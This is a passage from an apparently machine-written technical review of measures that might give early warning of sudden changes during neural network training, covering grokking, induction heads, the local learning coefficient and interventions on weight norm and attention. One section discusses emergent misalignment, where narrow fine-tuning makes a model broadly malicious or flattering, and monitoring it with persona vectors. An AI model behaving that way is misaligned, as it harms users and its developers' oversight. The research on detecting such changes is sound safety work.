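| Critical dimension (Chou and colleagues) | Addition, rearrangements, parity, images | Which layer to measure and how to group the inputs | 5 to 50% of the total fall, on test examples |
| Refitted readout (*Flat Loss, Evolving Features*) | Addition, several primes | Strength and form of the penalty | At least 3,100 steps ahead in the main one-hidden-layer runs, but behind in transformers |
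| Probes (*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*) | Several arithmetic, list and graph tasks | Which values to look for | Ahead of the loss, with no lead times given |
| Embedding distance (Gu and colleagues) | Arithmetic, four primes | The order of the numbers | Roughly in step with test loss |

The critical dimension seems the most general of the four measures, because the procedure stayed the same across several tasks and two kinds of network. For networks this small, computing it takes only about a minute per checkpoint. But it needs groups of inputs that share an answer, which are natural when there are 113 possible answers and much less so for a language model, where almost any text can follow a prompt. Probes are the least general, because a researcher has to know a standard algorithm for the task before deciding what to look for, though not whether the network uses that algorithm.

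Tuning the training runs can also make a measure look more reliable than it is. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* searched 96 runs modulo 17 without finding a suitable set-up, then found one among 48 runs modulo 23 and 31. It fixed that set-up before starting the 20 runs in its main experiment, so the new readout's lead didn't come from picking the best runs. But the paper measured that lead in a set-up it had chosen partly because the network generalised late while the loss was flat.

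The biggest gap in the evidence concerns false alarms, which can only be found in training runs where the sudden change never happens. Chou and colleagues compared their grokking runs with runs in which they had removed the delay, for instance by training on 75% of the rearrangement pairs instead of 42%. Such comparisons can show that a pattern is specific to grokking, but they can't reveal false alarms. The random networks in the probing experiments can't either, because they haven't been trained.

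A further experiment in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* shows why this matters. In ten runs of addition modulo 101, the new readout reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs. One condition for success was that it reached 50% at least 1,000 steps before the network did, or that the network never reached 50% within the 40,000 steps. This rule is sensible for testing whether a representation can be ahead of the network's output. But if the readout were used as an alarm, a run in which the network never reached 50% would be a false alarm, or at best a warning that nobody could confirm before the run ended.

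## Observations of language models during training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nobody knows the complete algorithm of a language model of any useful size, so researchers cannot compute an equivalent of restricted loss. Instead, they save checkpoints, score parts of the network at each one, and look for scores that change before the model's abilities do.

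### Induction heads

The best-known structure that researchers have tracked this way is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions the name Dursley, which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" comes up again, the induction head makes "urs" a more likely prediction. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

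1. At every position, the previous-token head adds a record of the token just before. The position of "urs" therefore holds a record of "D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head gives most of its attention to earlier positions that hold a record of "D". Here that is the position of "urs".
3. It copies the token from that position, which raises the logit for "urs".

A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the second head has to read what the first has written.

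Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. These heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't rely on memorised phrases. It can also make predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models that had just formed induction heads became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

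Researchers find induction heads by computing a prefix-matching score. They give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, such as K T B Q M K T B Q M. At the second K, an induction head should attend to the first T, the token that followed the first K. The score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token, so a perfect induction head scores 1. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict the second copy from its general knowledge of language.

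Larger models have induction heads too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. These scores come from the finished model, so they don't show when the heads formed.

### The bump in the loss curve

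Language models usually predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because they have more context by then. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, so a more negative score indicates stronger in-context learning.

In their models, the difference was less than 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had grown to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models had no bump, never formed induction heads and gained little in-context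 learning.

Because the overall loss averages over many kinds of prediction, a visible bump in it suggests a widespread change in the model. The bump didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, in some cases based on about 15 checkpoints.

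The prefix-matching score helps to explain the improvement, but it gave no early warning in these runs because the heads and the ability appeared in the same window.

Later research suggests that individual heads may change less abruptly than the model as a whole. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and others (2024) in which many heads gradually became induction-like. The heads' contributions largely added together, and the sharp change appeared in their total.

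The heads may also change roles after the bump. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads can turn into function vector heads, which carry information about the task and come to dominate learning from a few examples in the prompt. In some artificial tasks, in-context learning appears and then disappears while the training loss is still falling. A progress measure tied to one head could therefore drop while the model keeps the ability, or stay high after the model has started doing the task another way.

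### The local learning coefficient

The prefix-matching score is useful only to someone who already knows about induction heads, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) requires no such knowledge. It measures how degenerate the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights) is around the network's current weights. The surface is degenerate where some changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

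More exactly, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. As ε shrinks, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, because there are many ways to change the weights without doing much harm.

With a single weight w, the volume is just the length of the range in which the loss stays below ε:

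| Loss near the minimum | Length of the range | LLC | Effect of making ε 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | Range shrinks 100-fold |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | Range shrinks 10-fold |
| Doesn't depend on w | Constant | 0 | No change |

If the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, its LLC is the sum of their LLCs. The LLC is therefore a little like half the number of weights in use. It doesn't measure how steep the surface is, since w² and 100w² have the same LLC.

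Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimator that needs only the loss:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at the current weights), with β = 1/log n

where n is the number of training examples. The nearby weights come from a sampler that starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient, a random push and a pull back towards the starting point. If the pull is weak, the sampler visits each setting with a probability proportional to e^(−nβ × loss), so it spends more time where the loss is low. When the loss is w², the average loss over these visits is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct LLC. When the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

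### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
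|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the position of each token and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the LLC fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Here, unlike in the larger models, the checkpoints were close enough together to show the induction circuit forming in order. The previous-token heads started to specialise before the induction heads did. An even earlier sign came from the weights. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes, using a composition score:

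‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ × ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, M is the matrix that determines where the later head attends, and ‖·‖ is the root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the later head ignores everything that the earlier one writes. For the heads that would make up the induction circuit, this connection began to form in the second stage, thousands of steps before in-context learning improved.

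A progress measure should detect hidden progress of this kind. But the researchers knew from the finished model which heads to look at. The model has many other pairs of heads, and a rising composition score in one of them might not have led to an induction head. The finding does not show whether anyone can predict when induction heads will form in a new run.

The fall in the LLC between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is harder to explain. The theory behind the LLC concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weight settings against the data, and not gradient descent. Roughly, it says that Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

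n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 569 and 697, so the first region is favored. Beyond about 20,000 examples, the second is favored because its lower loss outweighs its higher LLC. Transitions like this raise the LLC. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the total, but Hoogland and colleagues say there is no full theory of the stages in which the LLC falls.

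The LLC fell more in a second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. The drop came between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many of the scaling weights just before the output shrank to zero. Over this period, the network continued to improve on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones.

These falls mean that a rising LLC can't simply be read as progress. An alarm based on the LLC would have to react to changes in either direction, and the LLC doesn't show what has changed.

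### How much the LLC depends on the settings

The sampler's estimates diverge if its gradient steps are too large, and it doesn't explore the neighbourhood properly if the steps are too small. If the pull towards the starting point is too weak, the sampler moves away to a better solution, and the estimate can become negative because the average loss nearby is lower than the loss at the checkpoint. Settings that work at the end of training may fail at earlier checkpoints.

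Hoogland and colleagues also replaced n/log n in the standard formula with m/log m, where m is the number of examples in each of the sampler's batches. With a very large n, the sampler has to take such small steps that it explores too slowly. The change lets it explore more widely, but estimates made with different settings may not be comparable. For m = 100, the multiplier is about 21.7, so if nearby weights had an average loss 1 higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate would be 21.7.

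The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were still stable when the pull was strong enough, but nobody has explained why.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks, whose true LLC can be calculated. The usual guarantees that a sampler will converge don't apply even to these networks, because their gradients can grow too fast. In practice, several samplers still recovered useful information in models with up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was a version of the standard sampler that adjusts the step size for each weight. This is reassuring, but deep linear networks are much simpler than transformers, and a transformer's estimate can't be checked against a known true value.

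Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-weight model took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Later runs with fewer samples took only about two hours each on Google's specialised AI chips.

Hoogland and colleagues marked the stages afterwards, which would be a problem even if their LLC estimates were perfect. They smoothed the whole LLC curve and then looked for points where it levelled off, so later values could affect whether they placed a boundary at a given step. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the slope that counts as flat. The first four stages appeared in all five seeds they tried, which suggests that the stages are real features of this kind of training, although the final stage split into more parts in three of those runs. But Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict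 a transition before it happened.

A refinement estimates the LLC separately for each attention head. According to Barez and colleagues, George Wang and others (2025) found that heads with the same function have similar LLC curves over training. They also found a previously unknown group of heads that memorise common combinations of tokens, even when other tokens come between them. This is good evidence that researchers can use the LLC to find structures they weren't looking for, though so far only in toy models.

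### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

A language model's overall loss can change smoothly even when the model makes sudden gains, as the combined loss did for the network trained on many parity tasks at once. Some of these gains are visible in the loss on individual tokens. Chang and others (2024) tracked one million held-out tokens through five training runs and found that the loss on some tokens rose or fell abruptly, at similar points in each run.

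Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, go further, because one token may depend on several abilities that the model learns at different times. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each token's loss by direction in weight space. Between two checkpoints, the part that belongs to direction b is approximately

(gradient of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

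plus a correction for curvature. Suppose there are two directions, the gradient is −2 along the first and +1 along the second, and the weights move 0.1 along each. Movement in the first direction lowers the loss by 0.2 and movement in the second raises it by 0.1. The token's loss falls by only 0.1, which hides two larger changes.

The method uses checkpoints from throughout the run to find the directions in which the loss surface curves most. It adds up the changes in each token's loss along each direction separately, then groups tokens whose running totals follow similar curves.

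Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether the groups would reveal the skill of carrying a 1, without telling the method that carrying exists:

| What the groups were based on | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
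| Change in loss on each token | 52% | 0% |
| Loss changes split by individual weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the digits of the answer but not the carries. With POLCA, the second direction alone produced a group in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry.

These results support the idea that the smooth loss curve hides a separate change related to carrying. However, the comparison probably favours POLCA, which forms groups separately for each of up to 50 directions and so has many more chances to produce a group with a high share of carries.

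The last column should also be read with caution. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the step where a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if, on average across the group, that step comes after the overall loss has flattened out. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even if it never changes sharply. The 35.5% therefore shows that many groups accelerated most after the plateau began, but not how sudden or large those changes were.

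In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the method produced groups based on grammar. One contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers kept 26 directions, and for 22 of them they could describe at least one group using no more than two parts of speech. They chose the final descriptions partly by hand, after looking at typical examples.

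POLCA can't yet warn of sudden changes during training, because it selects directions by whether they lowered the loss over the whole run. For each direction, it also discards the tokens whose loss rose, which were about half of all tokens in the Wikipedia model. It needs closely spaced checkpoints, 20 steps apart in the addition experiment. A drop in loss along one direction is evidence of a change inside the model, but not necessarily of a testable ability, because movement in another direction can cancel out its effect on the model's predictions.

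### Routing in a mixture-of-experts model

Few studies of this kind have used models as large as those in practical use. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues asked whether the choice of experts shows the model starting to generalise after its training loss has levelled off.

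For each piece of text, the researchers listed the experts that received most of the routing weight in each layer. Their first measure, pathway distance, is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into another's. For example, changing 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one deletion. Early in training, most texts used nearly the same experts, so the distance was low. It rose as the texts began to use different experts, then fell again after the loss on those texts had settled. A low value alone therefore can't distinguish early training from late training.

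The second measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts used in neighbouring layers for the same text. Its published formula gives higher values for more erratic routing, but the paper reports that higher values go with better accuracy and interprets this as a benefit of smoother routing. The formula and the reported results seem to have opposite signs.

Both measures correlated strongly with accuracy on benchmark tests:

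| Measure | Range of correlations with accuracy over four subject areas |
|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.93 to −0.98 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.07 to 0.79 |
| Validation loss | −0.58 to 0.55 |

These correlations provide no evidence about early warning, because Li and colleagues used only those of their ten checkpoints that came after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The rank correlations they report for mathematics, such as 0.9487 and 0.3162, are the values that four checkpoints with one tie would produce.

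With so few data points, almost anything that changes steadily will appear to track accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 40, 45, 51, 55, 60 and 64% at six equally spaced checkpoints, its correlation with the checkpoint number is 0.998. The paper compares its measures with training and validation loss, but comparing them with elapsed time would be a more demanding test.

Li and colleagues also claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, at different times for different groups of texts and test questions. Part of this pattern comes from how they formed the groups. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so the model got every question in a group wrong at the checkpoint before. The group's accuracy must therefore jump from 0 to 100% between the two checkpoints, however gradually the model was learning.

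The delay between the settling of the training loss and this jump is more informative, but it differs from the delay in the arithmetic experiments. OLMoE is trained on most of its text only about once, and its loss on a text can settle before it has been trained on that text at all, so "memorisation" is a loose description. The routing measures may still be useful, since they require no test questions and take little compute. Testing this would require closely spaced checkpoints from before the rise in accuracy, preferably from more than one model.

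### Fine-tuning and misalignment

Sudden changes could also matter in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. A developer would want to notice this before fine-tuning ends.

One candidate measure comes from persona vectors, which Chen and others (2025) developed. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter the user. If v is the vector and x is the model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, the model's position along it is

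x·v / ‖v‖

and a developer could calculate this at every checkpoint. According to Barez and colleagues, changes in a model's traits during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the relevant vector. Other researchers have used related features of the activations to predict whether a fine-tuned model will become broadly misaligned.

This evidence makes persona vectors a plausible way to monitor fine-tuning, especially since the direction is fixed before the run begins and so doesn't depend on its outcome. But a correlation between movement along the vector and the final trait doesn't show that the movement comes before the change in behaviour. Measuring lead time would require recording the model's behaviour and its position along the vector at the same closely spaced checkpoints. Fine-tuning on harmless examples would provide negative runs for comparison.

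### Changes that happen together

A model's internal structures often change at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. Induction heads form alongside other specialised heads, including some that follow grammar. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the model's predictions also match human reading times best during this period. Any of these changes would correlate with in-context learning, even if it did not contribute to that ability.

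Olsson and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The important change in their models may have been that the layers learned to work together, which then allowed induction heads and several other mechanisms to form. Induction heads would then still be a reliable sign of the change, even if they weren't responsible for all of the improvement.

Widely spaced checkpoints make the problem worse. For the largest models, the bump came about 1 to 2% of the way through a training run of roughly 250 billion tokens. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 17 billion tokens apart, so the whole bump would fall between two of them. All the changes in that interval would appear simultaneous, even if one structure had formed a billion tokens before another.

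Evidence is stronger when measurements show which change came first. Zucchet and others (2025) found that attention circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improves quickly. But one change can regularly precede another without causing it. Previous-token heads, for example, might form first only because they are easier to learn. Repeating the training with more random seeds would show whether the order is reliable, but not whether the later change depends on the earlier one. In one experiment, suppressing the attention patterns that follow grammar delayed the model's grammatical ability, which is evidence that the ability depends on those patterns.

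## Interventions: does changing the measure change the outcome?

An internal change that always comes before a change in behaviour may not cause it, because both may result from something else. For example, weight decay shrinks a grokking network's weights and also removes its memorised answers. If the weight norm fell around step 8,000 and test accuracy rose around step 10,000 in every run, the falling norm would be a reliable warning sign even if only the removal of memorised answers caused the rise in accuracy.

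An intervention can separate these possibilities. If two runs start from the same weights and differ by only one change, any difference in outcome must come from that change. But the change may affect more than its target. In a network with three layers of weights, multiplying every weight by 1.15 multiplies the outputs by roughly 1.15³, or 1.5. The network becomes more confident, its gradients change, and each training step becomes smaller relative to the weights. If this network generalises later than the unchanged one, any of these effects could be the reason.

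### Holding the weight norm fixed

*Omnigrok* proposed that networks generalise when their weight norm is in a certain range, and that weight decay brings them there. Other researchers doubt that the norm causes generalisation. Golechha (2024), for instance, reported grokking without weight decay while the norm was rising.

The preprint *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small networks, mainly with addition modulo 59. In undisturbed runs, the norm rose as the network memorised and then fell. Test accuracy reached 90% when the norm was about 55, whether the network had trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. This looks like a threshold that the norm has to reach.

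To find out, they let each network memorise its training pairs, then multiplied all its weights by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise over 16 seeds:

| Norm held at | Relative to the usual norm (ρ) | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
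| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks could generalise at every level, so there is no threshold. But the level made a large difference to the timing, which roughly follows

time to generalise ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5.

Raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value therefore slightly more than doubles the wait. The same exponent fits four moduli from 41 to 71. At ρ = 1.30 the wait is about 0.7 times what the formula predicts, so the formula stops holding before ρ gets that high.

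Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. At the highest level and the lower learning rate, none of the networks had generalised by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000, so a short run can be misleading.

In the table, even an eightfold rise in the learning rate falls far short of cancelling out the effect of a 53% rise in the norm. Some researchers argue that the size of each update relative to the weights is what matters, but if that were the whole explanation, raising the learning rate by 53% would be enough.

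The size of the network's outputs is harder to rule out as an explanation. Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the effect was stronger than in the simpler network, with an exponent of about 15. The norm therefore seems to matter because it sets the scale of the outputs. Most large language models use some kind of normalisation, so the law probably doesn't apply to them in this form.

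It is also unclear how much effect the norm has beyond that of weight decay. Truong and colleagues accept that holding the norm low is indistinguishable from using stronger decay, but say that no decay setting reproduces the slow runs with a high norm. That claim seems too strong, because they compared only decay strengths from 1 to 8. Elsewhere they report that undisturbed networks with a strength of 0.3 generalise at a norm of about 63, the same norm as at ρ = 1.15. On sparse parity, they found that holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay.

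The norm affects when a network generalises, but it isn't a good alarm for generalisation. An alarm set to go off when the norm falls to 55 would miss generalisation in a network whose norm is held at 63. Howe's norm-based forecasts failed under intervention in a similar way.

### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, also a preprint, briefly changed the weight decay and measured how much earlier or later the network generalised. They copied the complete state of training at a chosen point on the plateau, raised or lowered the decay for 500 steps, then restored the original decay and continued training. They tried ten sizes of change at starting points 25 steps apart. With 70 undisturbed runs, this produced 239,260 branches.

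The pulses were fairly gentle. The strongest would shrink the weights by an extra 12% over its 500 steps if the gradient did not offset this.

The tasks were modular addition, sparse parity and parity matching, in which the network has to tell whether two numbers are both even or both odd. In one parity-matching run, early pulses had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. A strong pulse might have less effect than a weak one, or the opposite effect. From about step 5,000 to 5,500, the effects became ordered. The more a pulse raised the decay, the earlier the network generalised, and the more it lowered the decay, the later. Test accuracy was still at chance then, and took about 4,000 more steps to reach 90%. The other tasks showed the same general pattern.

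Late pulses also had less effect on which solution the network found. Lin and Wang took the disturbed and undisturbed networks when each reached 95% accuracy and measured the test loss along the straight line between their weights. After early pulses, the loss often rose steeply along this line, which suggests two separate solutions. After late pulses, it barely rose, although the pulses still changed the timing.

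The weight norm doesn't explain this reorganisation on parity matching. For most of the plateau in the undisturbed runs, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the end of memorisation. Its changes were also uncorrelated with changes in how orderly the responses were (median rank correlation −0.03). On the other two tasks, the norm fell before the network generalised, so this finding applies only to parity matching.

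Even on parity matching, the result comes from unusual runs. Of 1,000 runs, only 105 had a long plateau followed by a clear rise, and Lin and Wang used the first 30 of these. They suggest that a long plateau on this task requires the forces that raise and lower the norm to stay balanced. If so, choosing runs with long plateaus also meant choosing runs with steady norms. This problem affects the ordering of the responses less, because the ordering was particularly consistent on modular addition, where they used 16 seeds without screening.

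On parity matching, the ordering appears much earlier than the older measures change. But in this form it cannot give a warning during training, because researchers have to train the branches until they generalise to learn how a pulse affects the time to generalise.

### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments mostly answer different questions. Truong and colleagues asked how long a network takes if its norm stays at a given level. Lin and Wang asked when a small change in weight decay starts to have a predictable effect, and whether drift in the norm explains the change.

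The norm can control the pace of grokking without measuring progress. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, the norm is held constant in a clamped run and the network still generalises, so the norm's value doesn't indicate how close the network is to generalising.

A steady norm on parity matching is therefore compatible with the delay law. Nobody has tested the law on that task, but if it held there with the same exponent, a 4% difference in the norm would change the waiting time by a factor of about 1.35.

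The two interventions also control different quantities. Truong and colleagues' clamp rescales the weights at every step to keep their norm fixed. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so the rescaling undoes that shrinkage and makes the decay almost irrelevant. The pulses instead change the decay and let the norm vary.

Results on temporary changes appear to conflict. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and let training continue, the norm soon recovered and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. Lin and Wang's pulses were also temporary, but their effects were lasting and ordered. These may be small effects that show up when many branches from the same starting point are compared. Alternatively, 500 steps of altered decay may change the balance between different weights, which a single rescaling doesn't do. Lin and Wang report the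 norm only for undisturbed runs, so it is unclear whether the pulses act through the norm.

The results do conflict with the idea that a falling norm is itself the hidden progress behind grokking.

### Boosting and suppressing the commutator defect

The commutator defect measures how much the order of training steps matters. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a single-author preprint, takes two batches of training examples, A and B, and compares the weights after a step on A then B with the weights after a step on B then A:

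defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, and the terms on the bottom are the lengths of the first steps on each batch.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1. The loss on A is w₁²/2, the loss on B is w₁w₂, and η is 0.1. Stepping on A and then B leads to (0.80, 0.91), while stepping on B and then A leads to (0.81, 0.90). These points are about 0.014 apart, and the defect is 1. If both losses were linear, the order wouldn't matter and the defect would be zero. A high defect therefore indicates that the loss surface is curved.

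Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value. It came before grokking on three kinds of task:

- in earlier work on modular arithmetic, by 600 to 1,600 steps
- on SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, by 800 to 112,000 steps in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised
- on Dyck, which involves predicting how deeply nested each bracket in a string is, by 200 to 65,000 steps.

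A related signal, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single main direction, was less reliable. It began to fall before grokking on modular arithmetic and Dyck, but on SCAN it kept rising until after the network had generalised.

The long lead times give little idea of when grokking will happen. At one learning rate on Dyck, the alarm went off at step 200 for all three seeds, but they generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu emphasises that lead time grows more than proportionally with the time to generalise. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would show the same pattern, with a lead of 50% of the run if grokking came at step 2,000 and 95% if it came at step 20,000.

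The alarm may also produce false positives. Xu reports none in six control runs without weight decay, but the evidence given is that none of the runs generalised, which doesn't show whether the alarm was triggered. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, the defect rose 30- to 50-fold in runs that never generalised, well above the tenfold threshold.

Xu then tried to raise or lower the defect during training. To raise it, Xu either added noise repeatedly or gave the weights one large push in a direction chosen to amplify the defect. To lower it, Xu removed or penalised the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of an ordinary run.

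| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated noise | No effect | About 32% faster | About 40% faster |
| One large push | No effect | Didn't generalise in the time allowed | About 50% faster |
| Removing part of the gradient | Didn't generalise | About 2.3 times as long | About 50% slower |
| Penalising part of the gradient | Didn't generalise | Didn't generalise in the time allowed | Slower |

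On SCAN, mildly boosting the defect seemed to help, but boosting it strongly stopped the network from generalising, so a higher defect does not always mean progress.

The 32% figure is also doubtful. Xu compares about 8,500 steps with the roughly 9,500 taken by the fastest undisturbed run, a gain of only 11%. A gain of 32% would imply a baseline of 12,500 steps, which may be an average over seeds. In the main SCAN experiments, undisturbed runs at the same learning rate took only 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

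Xu concludes that curvature outside the main directions is necessary for grokking on all three tasks, but the Dyck networks generalised under both kinds of suppression. Confining a network to a few directions would also slow many kinds of learning, even if the defect had no effect. A useful control would remove an equally large part of the gradient, chosen in some other way.

### Suppressing grammar in BERT

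Researchers have also intervened on specific structures in language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 of training, BERT develops attention to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, shortly before its scores on a grammar test rise.

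To test whether the attention pattern mattered, they trained new models with an extra term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it. The grammar test asks the model to prefer the correct sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50%. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss | Grammar score |
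|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern removed the sudden rise in grammatical ability and lowered the final score. It probably affected grammar specifically, rather than only damaging the model in general, because promoting the pattern raised the loss more than suppressing it did but didn't lower the grammar score. The suppressed model still kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it found other ways to represent some of the grammar. Their description of the pattern as necessary is therefore too strong for the test as a whole.

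Promoting the pattern didn't improve the grammar score, so a stronger pattern isn't always better. Brief suppression made the pattern appear sooner and more strongly, while prolonged suppression stopped it from appearing properly. Models did worst when the suppression was lifted at around step 6,000, while they were learning an alternative strategy.

Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with the model's abilities, so someone relying on observation alone might have wrongly concluded that the pattern was unimportant.

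### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Adding a penalty to the loss can affect training in many ways. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method called clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training. They trained small two-layer transformers to label a handwritten character by copying the label of a matching example in the same input. Each character's label changed from one input to the next, so the network couldn't memorise it.

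The trained network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing any one head barely affected accuracy, and removing even the strongest lowered it by only about 1 percentage point. The strongest head on its own reached 98% accuracy, so removing it had little effect only because the other heads could compensate.

Singh and colleagues then trained the network from the start with only one second-layer head active. Any one head was enough for the network to learn the task, but it learned later than with all eight.

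Further clamping experiments suggested that three parts of the circuit develop smoothly and may together produce the sudden improvement. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed was easy to learn. Smooth changes in the parts can combine into a steep one. Suppose success equals the product of the three parts' strengths. It is then only 0.125 when each strength is 0.5, but 0.73 when each is 0.9. Fixing two of the strengths at 1 from the start would make success rise in step with the third, so clamping can reveal which part is limiting the circuit.

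### Changing a finished model or changing its training

Removing a structure from a trained model may have a different effect from preventing it from forming. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) investigated why language models usually match human reading times less closely once induction heads and grammar heads have formed.

Removing heads one at a time gave mixed results. In one model with 70 million weights, removing the more induction-like heads tended to improve the match with one set of reading times, but the relationship was reversed in some smaller models. Suppressing the formation of specialised heads during training reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the formation of these heads causes the decline indirectly, by changing what the model learns afterwards, and that removing a head later can't undo this change.

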